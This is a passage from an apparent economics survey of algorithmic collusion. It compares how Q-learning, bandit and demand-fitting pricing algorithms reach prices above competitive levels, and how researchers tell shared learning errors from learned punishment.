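The learning rules also differ. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, a payoff that is 1.7 below Bob's estimate lowers the estimate by 0.085, however long he has been playing. If he instead averages all his payoffs from cooperating, and has cooperated 10,000 times, the same payoff lowers the estimate by only 0.00017. An agent that averages its whole past therefore reacts more slowly to an opponent's defection the more often it has cooperated before.

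The time horizons also differ. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated 100,000 periods, while the result for constant exploration concerns infinitely many. The two approaches may agree over very long horizons, since Xu and Zhao proved that Q-learners with a constant learning rate also defect almost all the time if exploration is rare enough.

The proof for agents that average their payoffs also has a gap. It shows, for each combination of favorite actions, that defecting would have the higher average if that combination lasted. But agents can leave joint defection before the averages settle, as they do in the coupling cycle.

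Suppose two such agents always favored the same action, with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1. Cooperating would have the better record if they had favored it in 0.7% to 99.3% of past periods. If the share rose above 99.3%, they would start defecting, which would lower it again, so it would stay near 99.3%, the value in Banchio and Mantegazza's smooth model. Agents that explore independently do not always favor the same action, so this calculation does not prove that their cooperation would last, but it shows that averaging alone does not rule it out.

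In the simulations, averaging past payoffs tends to lead to competition. The epsilon-greedy sellers in Hansen and colleagues' market judged each price by its average past profit, explored at a rate of 0.01 and charged about 0.41 after 2 million periods. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they do not show how quickly cooperation disappears when agents give old payoffs more weight.

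### Different algorithms and more sellers

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for mean-based algorithms. These algorithms almost never take an action whose average payoff is clearly below another's, and they apply this rule more strictly over time. The average covers what the action would have earned in every past period, including those in which the agent chose a different action.

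This removes the comparison problem behind coupling, as all-action updating does, because defecting always has the higher average payoff in the investment game. An agent that sees only its own payoffs can still estimate these averages by inverse probability weighting, as Exp3 does.

The paper proves that if all sellers use mean-based algorithms, they almost always charge prices that survive the repeated removal of dominated prices. In two standard models of price competition with identical sellers, this leaves only the equilibrium price or two neighboring prices. In one model, all buyers choose the cheapest seller, and in the other, demand changes linearly with both prices. The result also holds when profits include random noise and when sellers enter at different times.

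The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. The paper treats known mean-based versions of Exp3 as impractical because they reduce their exploration so slowly. Most of its simulations therefore use algorithms that the theorem does not cover, including a version of Exp3 with a constant exploration rate.

In these simulations, two sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 periods in each of five markets. Epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the estimated probability that it is best, all led to prices near equilibrium. Only pairs of UCB sellers charged clearly higher prices, and their prices varied widely between runs. When a UCB seller faced a different algorithm, prices were close to equilibrium, though slightly higher against epsilon-greedy.

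The paper also tests Q-learning for comparison and concludes that it can lead to high prices when every seller uses it. With UCB, prices were much lower when there were more than three sellers, and the increase above equilibrium disappeared as more joined.

These findings suggest that synchronized experiments are fragile when firms use different software. But Douglas and colleagues warn that competing firms may buy their pricing algorithm from the same supplier. That would restore much of the symmetry, although differences in settings, starting dates and demand would remain.

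### Shocks that hit both players

Noise makes UCB sellers' prices diverge only if it affects the sellers differently. If two sellers with the same history charged the same price and received the same random shock, they would still earn the same profit and keep choosing the same prices. For Q-learners, common shocks can even start cooperation.

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studies memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with random payoffs. Each player receives either 5 or nothing, and cooperating costs 2.5. The probability of receiving 5 is 20% if neither player cooperates, 50% if one does and 90% if both do. The average payoffs are therefore 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 2.5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

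Compte compared two versions of this game with identical average payoffs. With common shocks, both players receive 5 or both receive nothing. With independent shocks, each player has a separate draw with the same probabilities. The table shows how often both players cooperated over 200,000 periods with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Exploration rate | Common shocks | Independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
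| 0.05 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 9% |
| 0.20 | 8% | 7% |

The difference arises during joint defection. If the players share a run of bad luck, their estimates for defecting fall together. Both estimates may drop below those for cooperating within a few periods, and the players then start cooperating at about the same time without either having to make a random trial.

With independent shocks, bad luck usually makes only one player switch. That player cooperates alone, earns nothing on average and soon goes back to defecting. In Compte's simulations at an exploration rate of 0.1, the median time until at least one player preferred cooperating was shorter with independent shocks (17 periods) than with common shocks (23 periods), but the other player was usually still defecting at that point. Cooperative phases lasted about equally long with both kinds of shock, while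 phases of joint defection were much longer with independent shocks.

Without noise, pairs have more trouble leaving joint defection, because both players must try cooperating at the same time, often more than once. In a similar game with fixed payoffs, Compte started pairs with low estimates and a slight preference for defecting. At a learning rate of 0.1, none left joint defection within 10,000 periods at any exploration rate up to 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate of 0.1, 92% did, because a few chance trials of joint cooperation were enough to change their preferences.

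Frequent exploration removes the advantage of common shocks because it makes the players take different actions more often, so their estimates diverge and they are less likely to switch together. This is why the two columns of the table are nearly equal at an exploration rate of 0.20.

The programs' owners can also offset the effect of independent shocks by biasing their programs toward cooperation. Compte let each player add a small fixed bonus to its estimate for cooperating before comparing the two actions. At an exploration rate of 0.1 and without a bonus, players earned 1.27 on average with common shocks and 1.12 with independent ones. When both used a bonus of 0.06, they earned 1.77 and 1.78 respectively. Neither could gain by switching to another of the seven available bonuses, so profit-seeking owners could settle on this bonus without an agreement.

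### Firms that change prices at different times

In the coupling cycle, both agents have to return to cooperation at nearly the same time. Most simulations make this easy by letting all agents choose a new action in every period. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* tests what happens without this assumption.

Its sellers change their prices at random times. Whenever one does, the other changes its price too with probability q. They always change prices at the same time if q = 1, and independently if q = 0. Each seller keeps its price until its next change, then learns from its average profit over that interval.

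Memoryless Q-learners chose among 20 prices with a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant exploration rate. At a given exploration rate, their profits generally rose with q. At q = 0, profits were close to the competitive level. Some settings with very frequent exploration also produced higher profits, but only because random trials pushed the average price up.

Independent timing harms cooperation in the investment game. Suppose Alice and Bob are both defecting, and Alice switches to cooperating. Bob cannot change his action until his next move, so she earns 1.8 and her estimate for cooperating falls. Meanwhile, Bob earns 3.8 from defecting, which raises his estimate for defecting just when he would need to abandon it. By the time he is ready to cooperate, Alice has often gone back to defecting.

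The paper illustrates this with two sellers, each choosing between two prices with an exploration rate of 0.2. For 100,000 updates they moved together, cycling between high and low prices. When their timing became independent, their estimates fell steadily and they ended up charging the low price most of the time. The paper presents this as one representative run, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how quickly cooperation usually breaks down.

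These results seem to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza's smooth model, in which, as Compte notes, players also update independently at random times. The size of the learning steps probably explains the difference. Each update in the smooth model is tiny, so a delay of one update hardly changes the estimates. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single interval of cooperating alone can make an agent switch back. The simulations do not show whether much smaller steps would let sellers with independent timing cooperate again.

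If timing matters as much as these simulations suggest, coupling among memoryless programs is less likely in ordinary retail markets, where stock levels and customer visits prompt firms to change prices at different times. But rules can align the timing, as in Western Australia, which since 2001 has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day. In repeated auctions, all bidders act in the same round, so staggered timing cannot prevent the coupling found in simulated advertising auctions.

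## Sellers that fit a demand curve and leave out their rivals

Q-learners and bandit algorithms keep a separate estimate for every price. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, argue that many firms use a simpler method in which they estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, charge the price that would earn the most on that curve, and re-estimate it as new sales come in. The curve often leaves out competitors' prices, because the firm cannot see them in real time or because a model with only the firm's own price is easier to fit.

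A seller that fits a demand curve and leaves out its rival's price makes a version of Alice's mistake. Its sales depend on both prices, and if the two tend to move together, the regression attributes part of the effect of the rival's price to the seller's own.

### The bias in the fitted slope

Suppose two sellers have no costs and each faces the demand

$$q = a - b\,p + c\,p' + \text{noise}$$

where p is its own price, p′ is its rival's price, and b is larger than c. A least-squares regression of q on p alone has a slope equal to the covariance of p and q divided by the variance of p. Substituting the true demand for q gives

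$$\text{slope} = -b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,p')}{\mathrm{Var}(p)} = -(b - c\,r)$$

Here r is how much higher the rival's price was, on average, when the seller's own price was one unit higher. The term cr is the omitted-variable bias. When r is positive, buyers seem less sensitive to the seller's price than they are. The seller appears to lose few customers when it raises its price because the rival's price usually rose too.

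The same formula describes the investment game if we replace b with 2 − g, c with g, and r with the difference between Bob's rate of cooperation when Alice cooperates and his rate when she defects.

The fitted intercept is a + cm′ − crm, where m and m′ are the average past prices of the seller and its rival. The best price on the fitted curve is therefore

$$p = \frac{a + c\,m' - c\,r\,m}{2(b - c\,r)}$$

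If both sellers keep charging the same price and r stays fixed, that price has to be

$$p = \frac{a}{2b - c - c\,r}$$

The table uses a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1. Its last two columns show what a seller could earn by changing its price while the rival stays at the resting price.

| r | Fitted slope | Resting price | Profit per seller | Best reply to that price | Profit from the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
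| −1 | −3 | 2.50 | 18.75 | 3.13 | 19.53 |
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 | 22.22 | 3.33 | 22.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.00 | 24.00 | 3.50 | 24.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 3.75 | 28.13 |

At r = 0 the sellers charge the Nash price, and at r = 1 they charge the monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit. At r = 0.5, each seller's fitted curve is 12 − 1.5p. The curve correctly predicts 6 sales at the price of 4, so the seller sees no sign that its model is wrong. At a price of 3.50 the curve predicts 6.75 sales, but the seller would actually make 7, so it misses a profitable price cut.

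The derivation shows that sellers underestimate how sensitive demand is to their own price, whereas Hansen, Misra and Pai write in the abstract of a working paper that sellers "overestimate own price sensitivity" and so charge more. Their wording is correct only if sensitivity means the signed slope, since −1.5 is greater than −2. In an appendix, they offer a version of this regression argument as "almost correct" intuition for their own sellers, which do not fit demand curves.

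### Which prices can persist

Some writers on revenue management had suggested that a model that leaves out rivals might still account for competition, because the seller's data come from a competitive market. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt examined this idea for two sellers in a repeated pricing game in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). Depending on what the sellers knew and how they estimated the rest, prices converged to the Nash equilibrium, to the cooperative solution, or to one of many other prices determined by the initial conditions. The sellers could earn more than at the Nash equilibrium.

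Baek and colleagues explain that the case with many possible prices arises when sellers have to estimate both the intercept and the slope. For each target price, Cooper and colleagues constructed a three-period history, with no demand noise, that would keep the sellers at that price. The following history does this for a price of 4 in the running example.

| Period | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's sales | Seller 2's sales |
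|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 onward | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

After period 3, r is 0.5 for both sellers, and both fit the curve 12 − 1.5p. They each charge 4 and sell 6 units, as the curve predicts. The new observation lies on the fitted line, so the line doesn't change and the sellers never change their prices again.

Baek and colleagues show that, after suitable early prices, two sellers can stay at any price from a/(2b) to the monopoly price, which is 2.50 to 5 in this example. The early prices are correlated in every case except the Nash price. Cooper and colleagues therefore identified the prices that can persist, but not which of them sellers would reach from an ordinary price history.

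### Correlation that builds up after independent trials

In Baek and colleagues' model, each seller first charges random prices around its own average, independently of the others, so the price histories start out uncorrelated. This phase represents the price history a firm has when it starts using the software, such as prices a manager set by hand. After that, the seller stops experimenting. In every period, it refits its demand curve to its whole history and charges the best price on that curve.

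At the end of the trials, r is close to zero, so a seller's first fitted price is its best reply to the rival's average trial price. Suppose both sellers tried prices around 3. The best reply is (10 + 3)/4 = 3.25, so both raise their prices. Both prices are now above their past averages at the same time, which makes their covariance positive. The fitted curves become less steep, and the sellers raise their prices again.

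A short calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each seller made 100 trials with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two sets of trials were exactly uncorrelated, and there are no demand shocks. The squared deviations of a seller's trial prices from their average then add up to 1. From that point on, the sellers always charge the same price, so each period adds the same amount to this sum as to the sum of cross-products that measures how the two prices move together. If X is the total added so far,

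$$r = \frac{X}{1 + X}$$

| Period after the trials | r | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 4.90 |

The price passes the Nash level of 3.33 in the third period and is close to the monopoly price after 20 periods. The sellers move together because both react to similar histories. They do not need to experiment in the same periods, unlike the sellers that synchronized under bandit rules.

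Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation does not fade in their model, using a fluid approximation in which both phases are long. Suppose all sellers are charging more than their own past averages. To drop below its average, a seller's price would first have to equal it. At that moment the price adds nothing to the variance or covariance that determine the seller's fitted slope, so the slope stops changing. Its rivals are still charging more than their averages, which pushes up the seller's fitted intercept and therefore its price. No seller can be the first to cross its average, so all their prices stay above their averages.

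Unlike coupled Q-learners, these sellers stop making trials, so they don't lapse repeatedly. Once their prices settle, nothing in their data contradicts the fitted curves.

### Where the trial prices have to lie

The argument requires that all sellers' first fitted prices move in the same direction. This happens if every seller's average trial price is below its best reply to the others' average, or every seller's is above. With trial averages of 3 and 3.2 in the running example, the best replies are 3.30 and 3.25, so both sellers raise their prices. With averages of 3 and 4, the best replies are 3.50 and 3.25, so the first seller raises its price while the second lowers its price, and their prices are negatively correlated at first.

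Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the Nash level whenever the sellers start by moving their prices together. Prices are above that level from the first fitted price onward if the trial averages were too high, but take some time to rise past it if the averages were too low.

When all sellers use the same trial average, the final price depends on that average. For very small trials and a long horizon, Baek and colleagues find three cases:

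- From a trial average below the Nash price, prices rise to the monopoly price.
- From an average between the Nash and monopoly prices, they stay at that average.
- From an average above the monopoly price, they fall to the monopoly price.

The formula for r explains these cases. With tiny trials, even a modest joint movement makes X large compared with the variation from the trials, so r can approach 1. Sellers that start at 4 need only r = 0.5 to remain there. They first cut their prices to 3.50, but this joint cut makes r positive, so they raise their prices again. With 100 trials of standard deviation 0.1, they return to about 3.9. Larger trials keep prices closer to the Nash level because they add more variation to each seller's price that is unrelated to the rival's price.

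For two sellers, the pairs of trial averages that meet the condition cover at least a quarter of the feasible range, whatever the demand parameters. Sellers that start outside this region still reach prices inside it or on its edge. If they later restart with trials around prices inside it, the condition holds from the start. With more sellers, the condition would rarely hold for averages drawn at random from the whole range. Baek and colleagues consider it more plausible that sellers stay near a common market price, and show that the condition then holds with probability at least one quarter for any number of sellers.

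Simulations suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. For ten sellers with clustered trial averages, 78.6% of the tested price bands led to average prices above the Nash level. The mean final price was 0.758, compared with a Nash price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1. The lowest result was 0.652, slightly below the Nash price.

Random demand shocks can also change the result. In 2,500 simulations with two sellers that tried prices just below the Nash level, about a quarter of the runs stayed near that level, and the rest ended close to the monopoly price.

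### A simulated rental market

Baek and colleagues then tested the pricing rule in a more detailed market based on apartments in Boston. They used census data to construct 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households. Households differ in how sensitive they are to rent and which features they want, based on estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim. The simulation treats each rental as an independent firm that sets its own rent. Each firm fits a simple logit curve, an S-shaped relationship between its rent and its share of renters, and ignores all other rents.

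The simulation needs a competitive benchmark, but nobody observes what Boston rents would be under perfect competition between individual landlords. Baek and colleagues therefore chose the rentals' costs so that the observed rents are a Nash equilibrium. Rents that maximize joint profit would be about 25% higher for a typical rental.

Each rental's seller experimented for 50 periods and then used its fitted demand curve to set rents for 450. Baek and colleagues varied the average trial rents from 20% below the observed level to 30% above it. The median final rent was above the Nash level over most of this range. The rental at the 10th percentile also ended above the Nash level, except when average trial rents were close to observed rents. The increase was largest when all sellers tried similar rents away from the Nash level, and smaller when trial rents varied more.

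Rents also rose quickly in four further settings. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were all above the Nash level after five periods of fitted pricing, and most of the rise came within the first 50. The mechanism therefore does not depend on linear demand, identical sellers or very long horizons. But the simulation provides no evidence that Boston landlords price this way or that their rents contain such a markup.

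### Trials that continue

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, reach a different conclusion for sellers that keep experimenting. Each seller works in batches, varying its price slightly around a base price that stays fixed during the batch, for example by switching between a control price and a test price. After each batch, it fits a linear demand curve to that batch's data alone and moves its base price part of the way towards the best price on the curve. Over time, the batches get longer and the price variations get smaller.

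If sellers don't see each other's prices and their trials are independent, their base prices converge to the Nash equilibrium under certain conditions on demand. If the trials are correlated, the prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium, an idea Bowley introduced in 1924 to describe sellers that expect a rival's price to change when they change their own. Light and Wang's sellers have no such expectation, but their biased demand curves lead them to the same prices. When sellers don't observe any rivals' prices, the rival's expected price change per unit change in a seller's own price is the covariance of the two sellers' trials divided by the variance of the seller's own, which is again r. For linear demand, the equilibrium price is therefore the resting price derived above.

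Trials can become correlated even if sellers do not coordinate. Light and Wang point to pricing software that updates many clients on the same schedule, limits on how often a marketplace accepts price changes, and sales events such as Black Friday. Suppose a shared scheduler makes two sellers post their test prices with probability 0.8 in half of the periods and 0.2 in the other half. The sellers draw independently at whichever probability applies. But when one posts its test price, the other does so 68% of the time, compared with 32% when the first does not. The value of r is therefore 0.36, and the resting price in the running example rises from 3.33 to 3.79.

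Their convergence proof requires a seller's own price to affect its demand strongly enough compared with its rivals' prices. For two sellers with linear demand and positive r, the condition is

$$(1 + 3r)\,c < 2b$$

In the example, this holds for any r below 1. Light and Wang assume that the correlation between sellers' trials settles at a fixed value, so their theorem does not cover correlation that arises from the pricing process itself.

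A seller that observes all its rivals' prices can include them in the regression, which removes the bias even when trials are correlated. Observing only some of them can push prices below the Nash level. Suppose two small sellers observe a large competitor's prices but not each other's. All trials have the same variance, and the correlation is 0.3 between the small sellers' trials and 0.7 between each small seller's trials and the large seller's. After controlling for the large seller's price, the correlation between the small sellers' trials is (0.3 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about −0.37. Each small seller then overestimates how sensitive demand is to its own price.

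Baek and colleagues describe two related papers. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2025), Lin and Sarıtaç derived a condition under which sellers that leave their rivals out of their demand curves converge to the competitive equilibrium. They also found that prices could be higher if the sellers' exploration was correlated or if one seller's algorithm responded faster than the other's. Yang, Gao and Wang (2026) found that sellers reached high prices when they imitated each other's prices, but reached the Nash equilibrium when they relied on independent trials alone.

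### How much exploration removes the bias

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show that prices do not always become competitive when sellers keep experimenting. Their sellers use their whole price history, as in Baek and colleagues' model, but add an independent random amount to every fitted price. These random amounts can shrink over time or stay the same size.

When the trials shrank, runs with identical settings ended at very different prices. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of 10,000 periods in which the variance of the trials fell with the square root of time, a standard schedule for a single seller without competitors. One run ended near the competitive price, one near the price that maximizes joint profit, and one in between. They prove that under such shrinking trials each seller's average price converges to a limit that depends on both the demand parameters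 and how the two prices happened to move together. This dependence produces the same range of possible limits that Cooper and colleagues had found.

Most runs ended above the Nash price when both sellers reduced their experimentation at the same rate, but prices clustered around the Nash level when one seller continued to experiment much more than the other. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so r cannot exceed the standard deviation of the rival's price divided by that of the seller's own price. If a seller's own price varies far more than its rival's, its r is therefore close to zero and it learns its true best reply. The other seller's r need not be close to zero, so that seller generally continues to lose profit from its biased curve.

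Wu and Zeevi argue that this gives each seller a reason to experiment more than its rival. If both follow this reasoning, they end up making trials of constant size forever. Each trial adds to the variance of the seller's own price, but independent trials add nothing on average to the covariance between the two prices. As joint movement becomes a negligible share of the variation, r falls to zero and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium.

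Wu and Zeevi's proof requires the trials to be strong compared with the effect of the omitted prices. This condition seems much stricter than necessary. It failed by one to two orders of magnitude in all 18 settings they simulated, but the sellers still approached the Nash equilibrium. Wu and Zeevi therefore interpret high prices among sellers that ignore rivals as "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

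### Does the correlation last?

Baek and colleagues conclude that correlation can arise from independent trials and persist. Light and Wang conclude that independent trials lead to the Nash equilibrium, and Wu and Zeevi conclude the same for trials that stay the same size. The models differ in how long the trials continue and in which data the sellers use.

| Model | Independent trials | Data for each fitted curve | Final prices |
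|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Only at the start | Whole history | Above Nash if sellers first move together |
| Light and Wang | Continue, but shrink | Latest batch | Nash |
| Wu and Zeevi, shrinking trials | Continue, but shrink | Whole history | Many possible prices |
| Wu and Zeevi, constant trials | Continue at the same size | Whole history | Nash |

Shrinking trials lead to the Nash equilibrium in Light and Wang's model but not in Wu and Zeevi's because of the data used in the regressions. In Baek and colleagues' model, r becomes positive because both sellers' prices rise or fall together over time. Light and Wang's sellers also change their base prices together, but only between batches, and each regression uses a single batch. Discarding old data therefore removes the bias even when the trials become very small.

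For sellers that keep all their data, the outcome depends on how large the trials are and how long they last. Baek and colleagues' sellers stop experimenting, so no further trials dilute the correlation that develops later. Baek and colleagues' theorems do not contradict those of Wu and Zeevi, who regard the result as complementary to their own findings on insufficient exploration. Baek and colleagues list continuing trials as a question for future work.

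The correlation may take very long to disappear even if the sellers continue their trials. Suppose the sellers in the running example keep making trials with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3% of the Nash price. Within about 1,000 periods, their joint rise towards the monopoly price adds more than 300 to the sum that measures how their prices move together. Each trial adds only 0.01 on average to the independent variation in a seller's price. It would therefore take more than 30,000 periods for r to fall to one half, or over 80 years if the sellers change prices daily. It would take even longer because the sellers would also lower their prices together, which adds to that sum again.

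Wu and Zeevi's simulations of constant exploration used much larger price trials, with standard deviations of roughly 15% to 30% of the competitive price. Their sellers approached the Nash equilibrium within 10,000 periods. If a firm experiments cautiously and never discards old data, high prices that are temporary in theory can therefore last as long as the firm uses its software.

Demand noise explains less of the disagreement, since all three models from 2026 include it. In Baek and colleagues' theorem, the initial trials become so numerous that random shocks average out. Wu and Zeevi show that the shocks do not average out if the total variation in a seller's own price remains bounded, because the seller then has too little information to distinguish the effect of its price from chance. A few lucky or unlucky periods can permanently change its fitted curve. This adds randomness to the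 final price but does not by itself raise it, and the increase comes from positive correlation between the sellers' prices.

### Does adding rivals' prices pay?

A seller that knew its true demand would cut its price when its rival charges 4 or 5, so it seems to have good reason to include the rival's price in its model. In Wu and Zeevi's analysis, sellers that include rivals' prices earn the Nash profit on average, whether or not the others do the same. Sellers that leave them out need permanent trials to avoid the bias, which cost b times their variance each period. Including rivals' prices is therefore the better choice whatever the other seller does.

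The advantage can be tiny. In the running example, trials with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduce each period's profit of 22.22 by only 0.02. The comparison also assumes that sellers without rivals' prices never stop experimenting. If both stop early and their prices rise together, each can earn up to 25, which is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that profits above the Nash level are possible. Wu and Zeevi reply that this outcome is unstable because either seller could gain by experimenting more.

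Light and Wang find that when trials remain correlated, observing the rival's price can raise or lower a seller's profit, even with two sellers and linear demand. The next table shows their equilibrium in the running example for two fixed values of r.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither seller includes the rival's price | 24.00 each | 24.94 each |
| Only one does: its profit | 23.96 | 25.87 |
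| Only one does: the other's profit | 22.19 | 21.16 |
| Both do | 22.22 each | 22.22 each |

At r = 0.9, the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which including the rival's price is the dominant choice. At r = 0.5, a seller that starts to include the rival's price corrects its demand curve and cuts its price from 4 to 3.46. The rival's sales fall, and its biased regression leads it to cut its price too, from 4 to 3.85. The first seller ends up with slightly less profit than before, so when both sellers leave out the rival's price, neither makes a lasting gain by correcting its model alone.

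## Telling shared errors from learned punishment

Neither sellers that ignore their rivals nor memoryless Q-learners can punish a price cut, but Q-learners that base each price on the previous period's prices can. If Q-learners with this memory keep their prices high, each may have learned that its rival would respond to a price cut, or both may be overlooking a cut that would be profitable.

The investment game shows the difference. Suppose g = 1.8 and γ = 0.9, and both agents use "win-stay, lose-shift". If Alice departs from the rule and defects once, she gains 0.2. In the next period they both defect, which lowers her payoff by 1.6, and then they return to cooperation. With the later loss discounted, the net effect is 0.2 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −1.24. If Bob has no memory, a single defection usually leaves his next action unchanged, so Alice keeps the 0.2.

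More generally, suppose a change of plan raises an agent's profit by G now and lowers it by L₁, L₂ and so on in later periods. The change pays if

$$G > \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t L_t$$

When shared errors keep prices high, some plans would earn an agent more against its rivals' current strategies, but the agents do not use them. No such plan exists, however long or complicated, in an equilibrium sustained by punishment.

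### A forced price cut

The best-known evidence for punishment comes from Calvano and colleagues. In their simulated market, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offer similar products and choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The one-period Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each seller remembers both prices from the previous period, so it distinguishes 225 situations and keeps 3,375 value estimates.

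The sellers began by choosing prices entirely at random. Their exploration rate then halved about every 170,000 periods in the main experiment. The discount factor was 0.95. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers gained on average 85% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought them over the Nash equilibrium.

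Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to charge, for one period, the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price, and afterwards let both sellers follow the rules they had learned. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

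After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further in the next period before recovering. Calvano and colleagues regard this overshooting as a sign of punishment, because they would not expect it from a system that drifts mechanically back to its resting point.

They also changed the conditions that punishment needs. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. Sellers without memory gained only slightly more than the 12% or so that the coarse price grid alone can produce. Finally, they compared each seller's rule with the best reply to its rival's rule. In about half of the sessions, both sellers played best replies in the situations that arose, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%.

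### Genuine and spurious collusion

Punishment cannot explain the high prices that Asker and colleagues found among memoryless sellers. *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), a note on this problem, calls collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are missing a chance to earn more. It classes spontaneous coupling as spurious.

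The note compares sellers that explore in two ways. Some start with optimistic estimates and make no random trials, as in the main simulations by Asker and colleagues. Others start with neutral estimates and make random trials that become less frequent over time. Both kinds compete in a market where buyers choose the cheaper product if its price is at most 2, and each unit costs 1 to supply.

Without memory, randomly exploring sellers almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while optimistic sellers settled much higher. With one period of memory, optimistic sellers charged high prices even when they placed almost no value on the future. Randomly exploring sellers did so only when they valued the future enough, and then they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. These patient sellers punished forced price cuts, but optimistic sellers that lacked memory or concern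 for the future did not.

This comparison shows that the mode of exploration matters, but the test based on the discount factor γ is hard to interpret because a higher discount factor also slows learning, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Once estimates have settled, a new payoff has a weight of about α(1 − γ) relative to what the seller already knows, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.15, this weight is 0.0975 when γ is 0.35 and 0.0075 when γ is 0.95, so the more patient sellers hold on to outdated estimates about 13 times as long. Xu and Zhao's memoryless learners also take longer to reach the equilibrium when they are more patient. Prices that rise with patience are therefore consistent with both shared errors and learned punishment.

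The exploration rate stated in the note fades 100 times as fast as in the 2020 experiment. In that experiment, random exploration alone led a seller to update each estimate about 20 times, and Calvano and colleagues considered four updates barely enough for decent learning. If the stated rate also applies to the sellers with memory, random exploration gave them about 0.2 updates per estimate.

### Could joint experimentation explain both patterns?

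In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) argues that simultaneous experiments and slow learning produce both the high prices and the apparent punishment, and that neither causes the other. Sellers first learn what each price earns while their rivals are also experimenting. When they all stop experimenting at the same time, these estimates become wrong, but they persist because no seller is still testing them.

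A calculation for the market of Calvano and colleagues shows how this could work. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the best price against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random is 1.58. This is already above the Nash price. Suppose two memoryless sellers have learned their profits against such a rival, then stop experimenting and always choose the same price. The table leaves out future profits.

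| Price | Estimate from the random phase | Profit when both charge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.314 | 0.266 |
| 1.62 | 0.312 | 0.280 |
| 1.66 | 0.308 | 0.293 |
| 1.70 | 0.301 | 0.304 |

When both sellers charge 1.58, each earns less than it expected, because its rival's price has dropped to 1.58 from an average of 1.70. Each seller lowers its estimate for 1.58 and tries other prices, which also earn less than expected. At 1.70 they earn slightly more than expected, so they stay there, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. Either seller could earn 0.321 by charging 1.58 while its rival stayed at 1.70, but its estimate for 1.58 now comes from periods when both charged that price.

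A similar argument might explain the price war after a forced cut. The cut puts both sellers in a situation they have rarely met since the early random phase. Their starting estimates favored a price of 1.58 in every situation, because Calvano and colleagues set them to the average profit against a rival that priced at random. A seller that still relied on such estimates would drop from 1.78 to about 1.58 after a cut of any size, close to the 1.54 that Calvano and colleagues observed. Prices would therefore overshoot after a small cut. But the sellers had updated these estimates since the start, so this calculation shows only that overshooting does not require a punishment strategy.

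Lambin considers this theory similar in spirit to that of Banchio and Mantegazza, but broader. It covers general demand systems and explains prices that settle permanently as well as cycles. Explaining settled prices matters because 64% of the sessions in the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues ended with constant prices.

Lambin reports that a memoryless version of the 2020 experiment also leads to prices above the Nash level, which would mean that the high prices do not depend on punishment. Calvano and colleagues, however, found only small profit gains without memory. The amount of exploration may explain the difference. A memoryless seller has 15 estimates instead of 3,375, so with an unchanged exploration schedule it tests each one 225 times as often. Removing memory therefore also removes most of the outdated estimates, unless the experimenter shortens the exploration phase to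 compensate.

### What more exploration does

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated traders that buy, store and sell a good, with battery operators as the main application. The traders observed only past market prices and their own payoffs, and quickly learned to act as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. In their simulations, a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring decentralized learning or by intervening while the traders were still learning.

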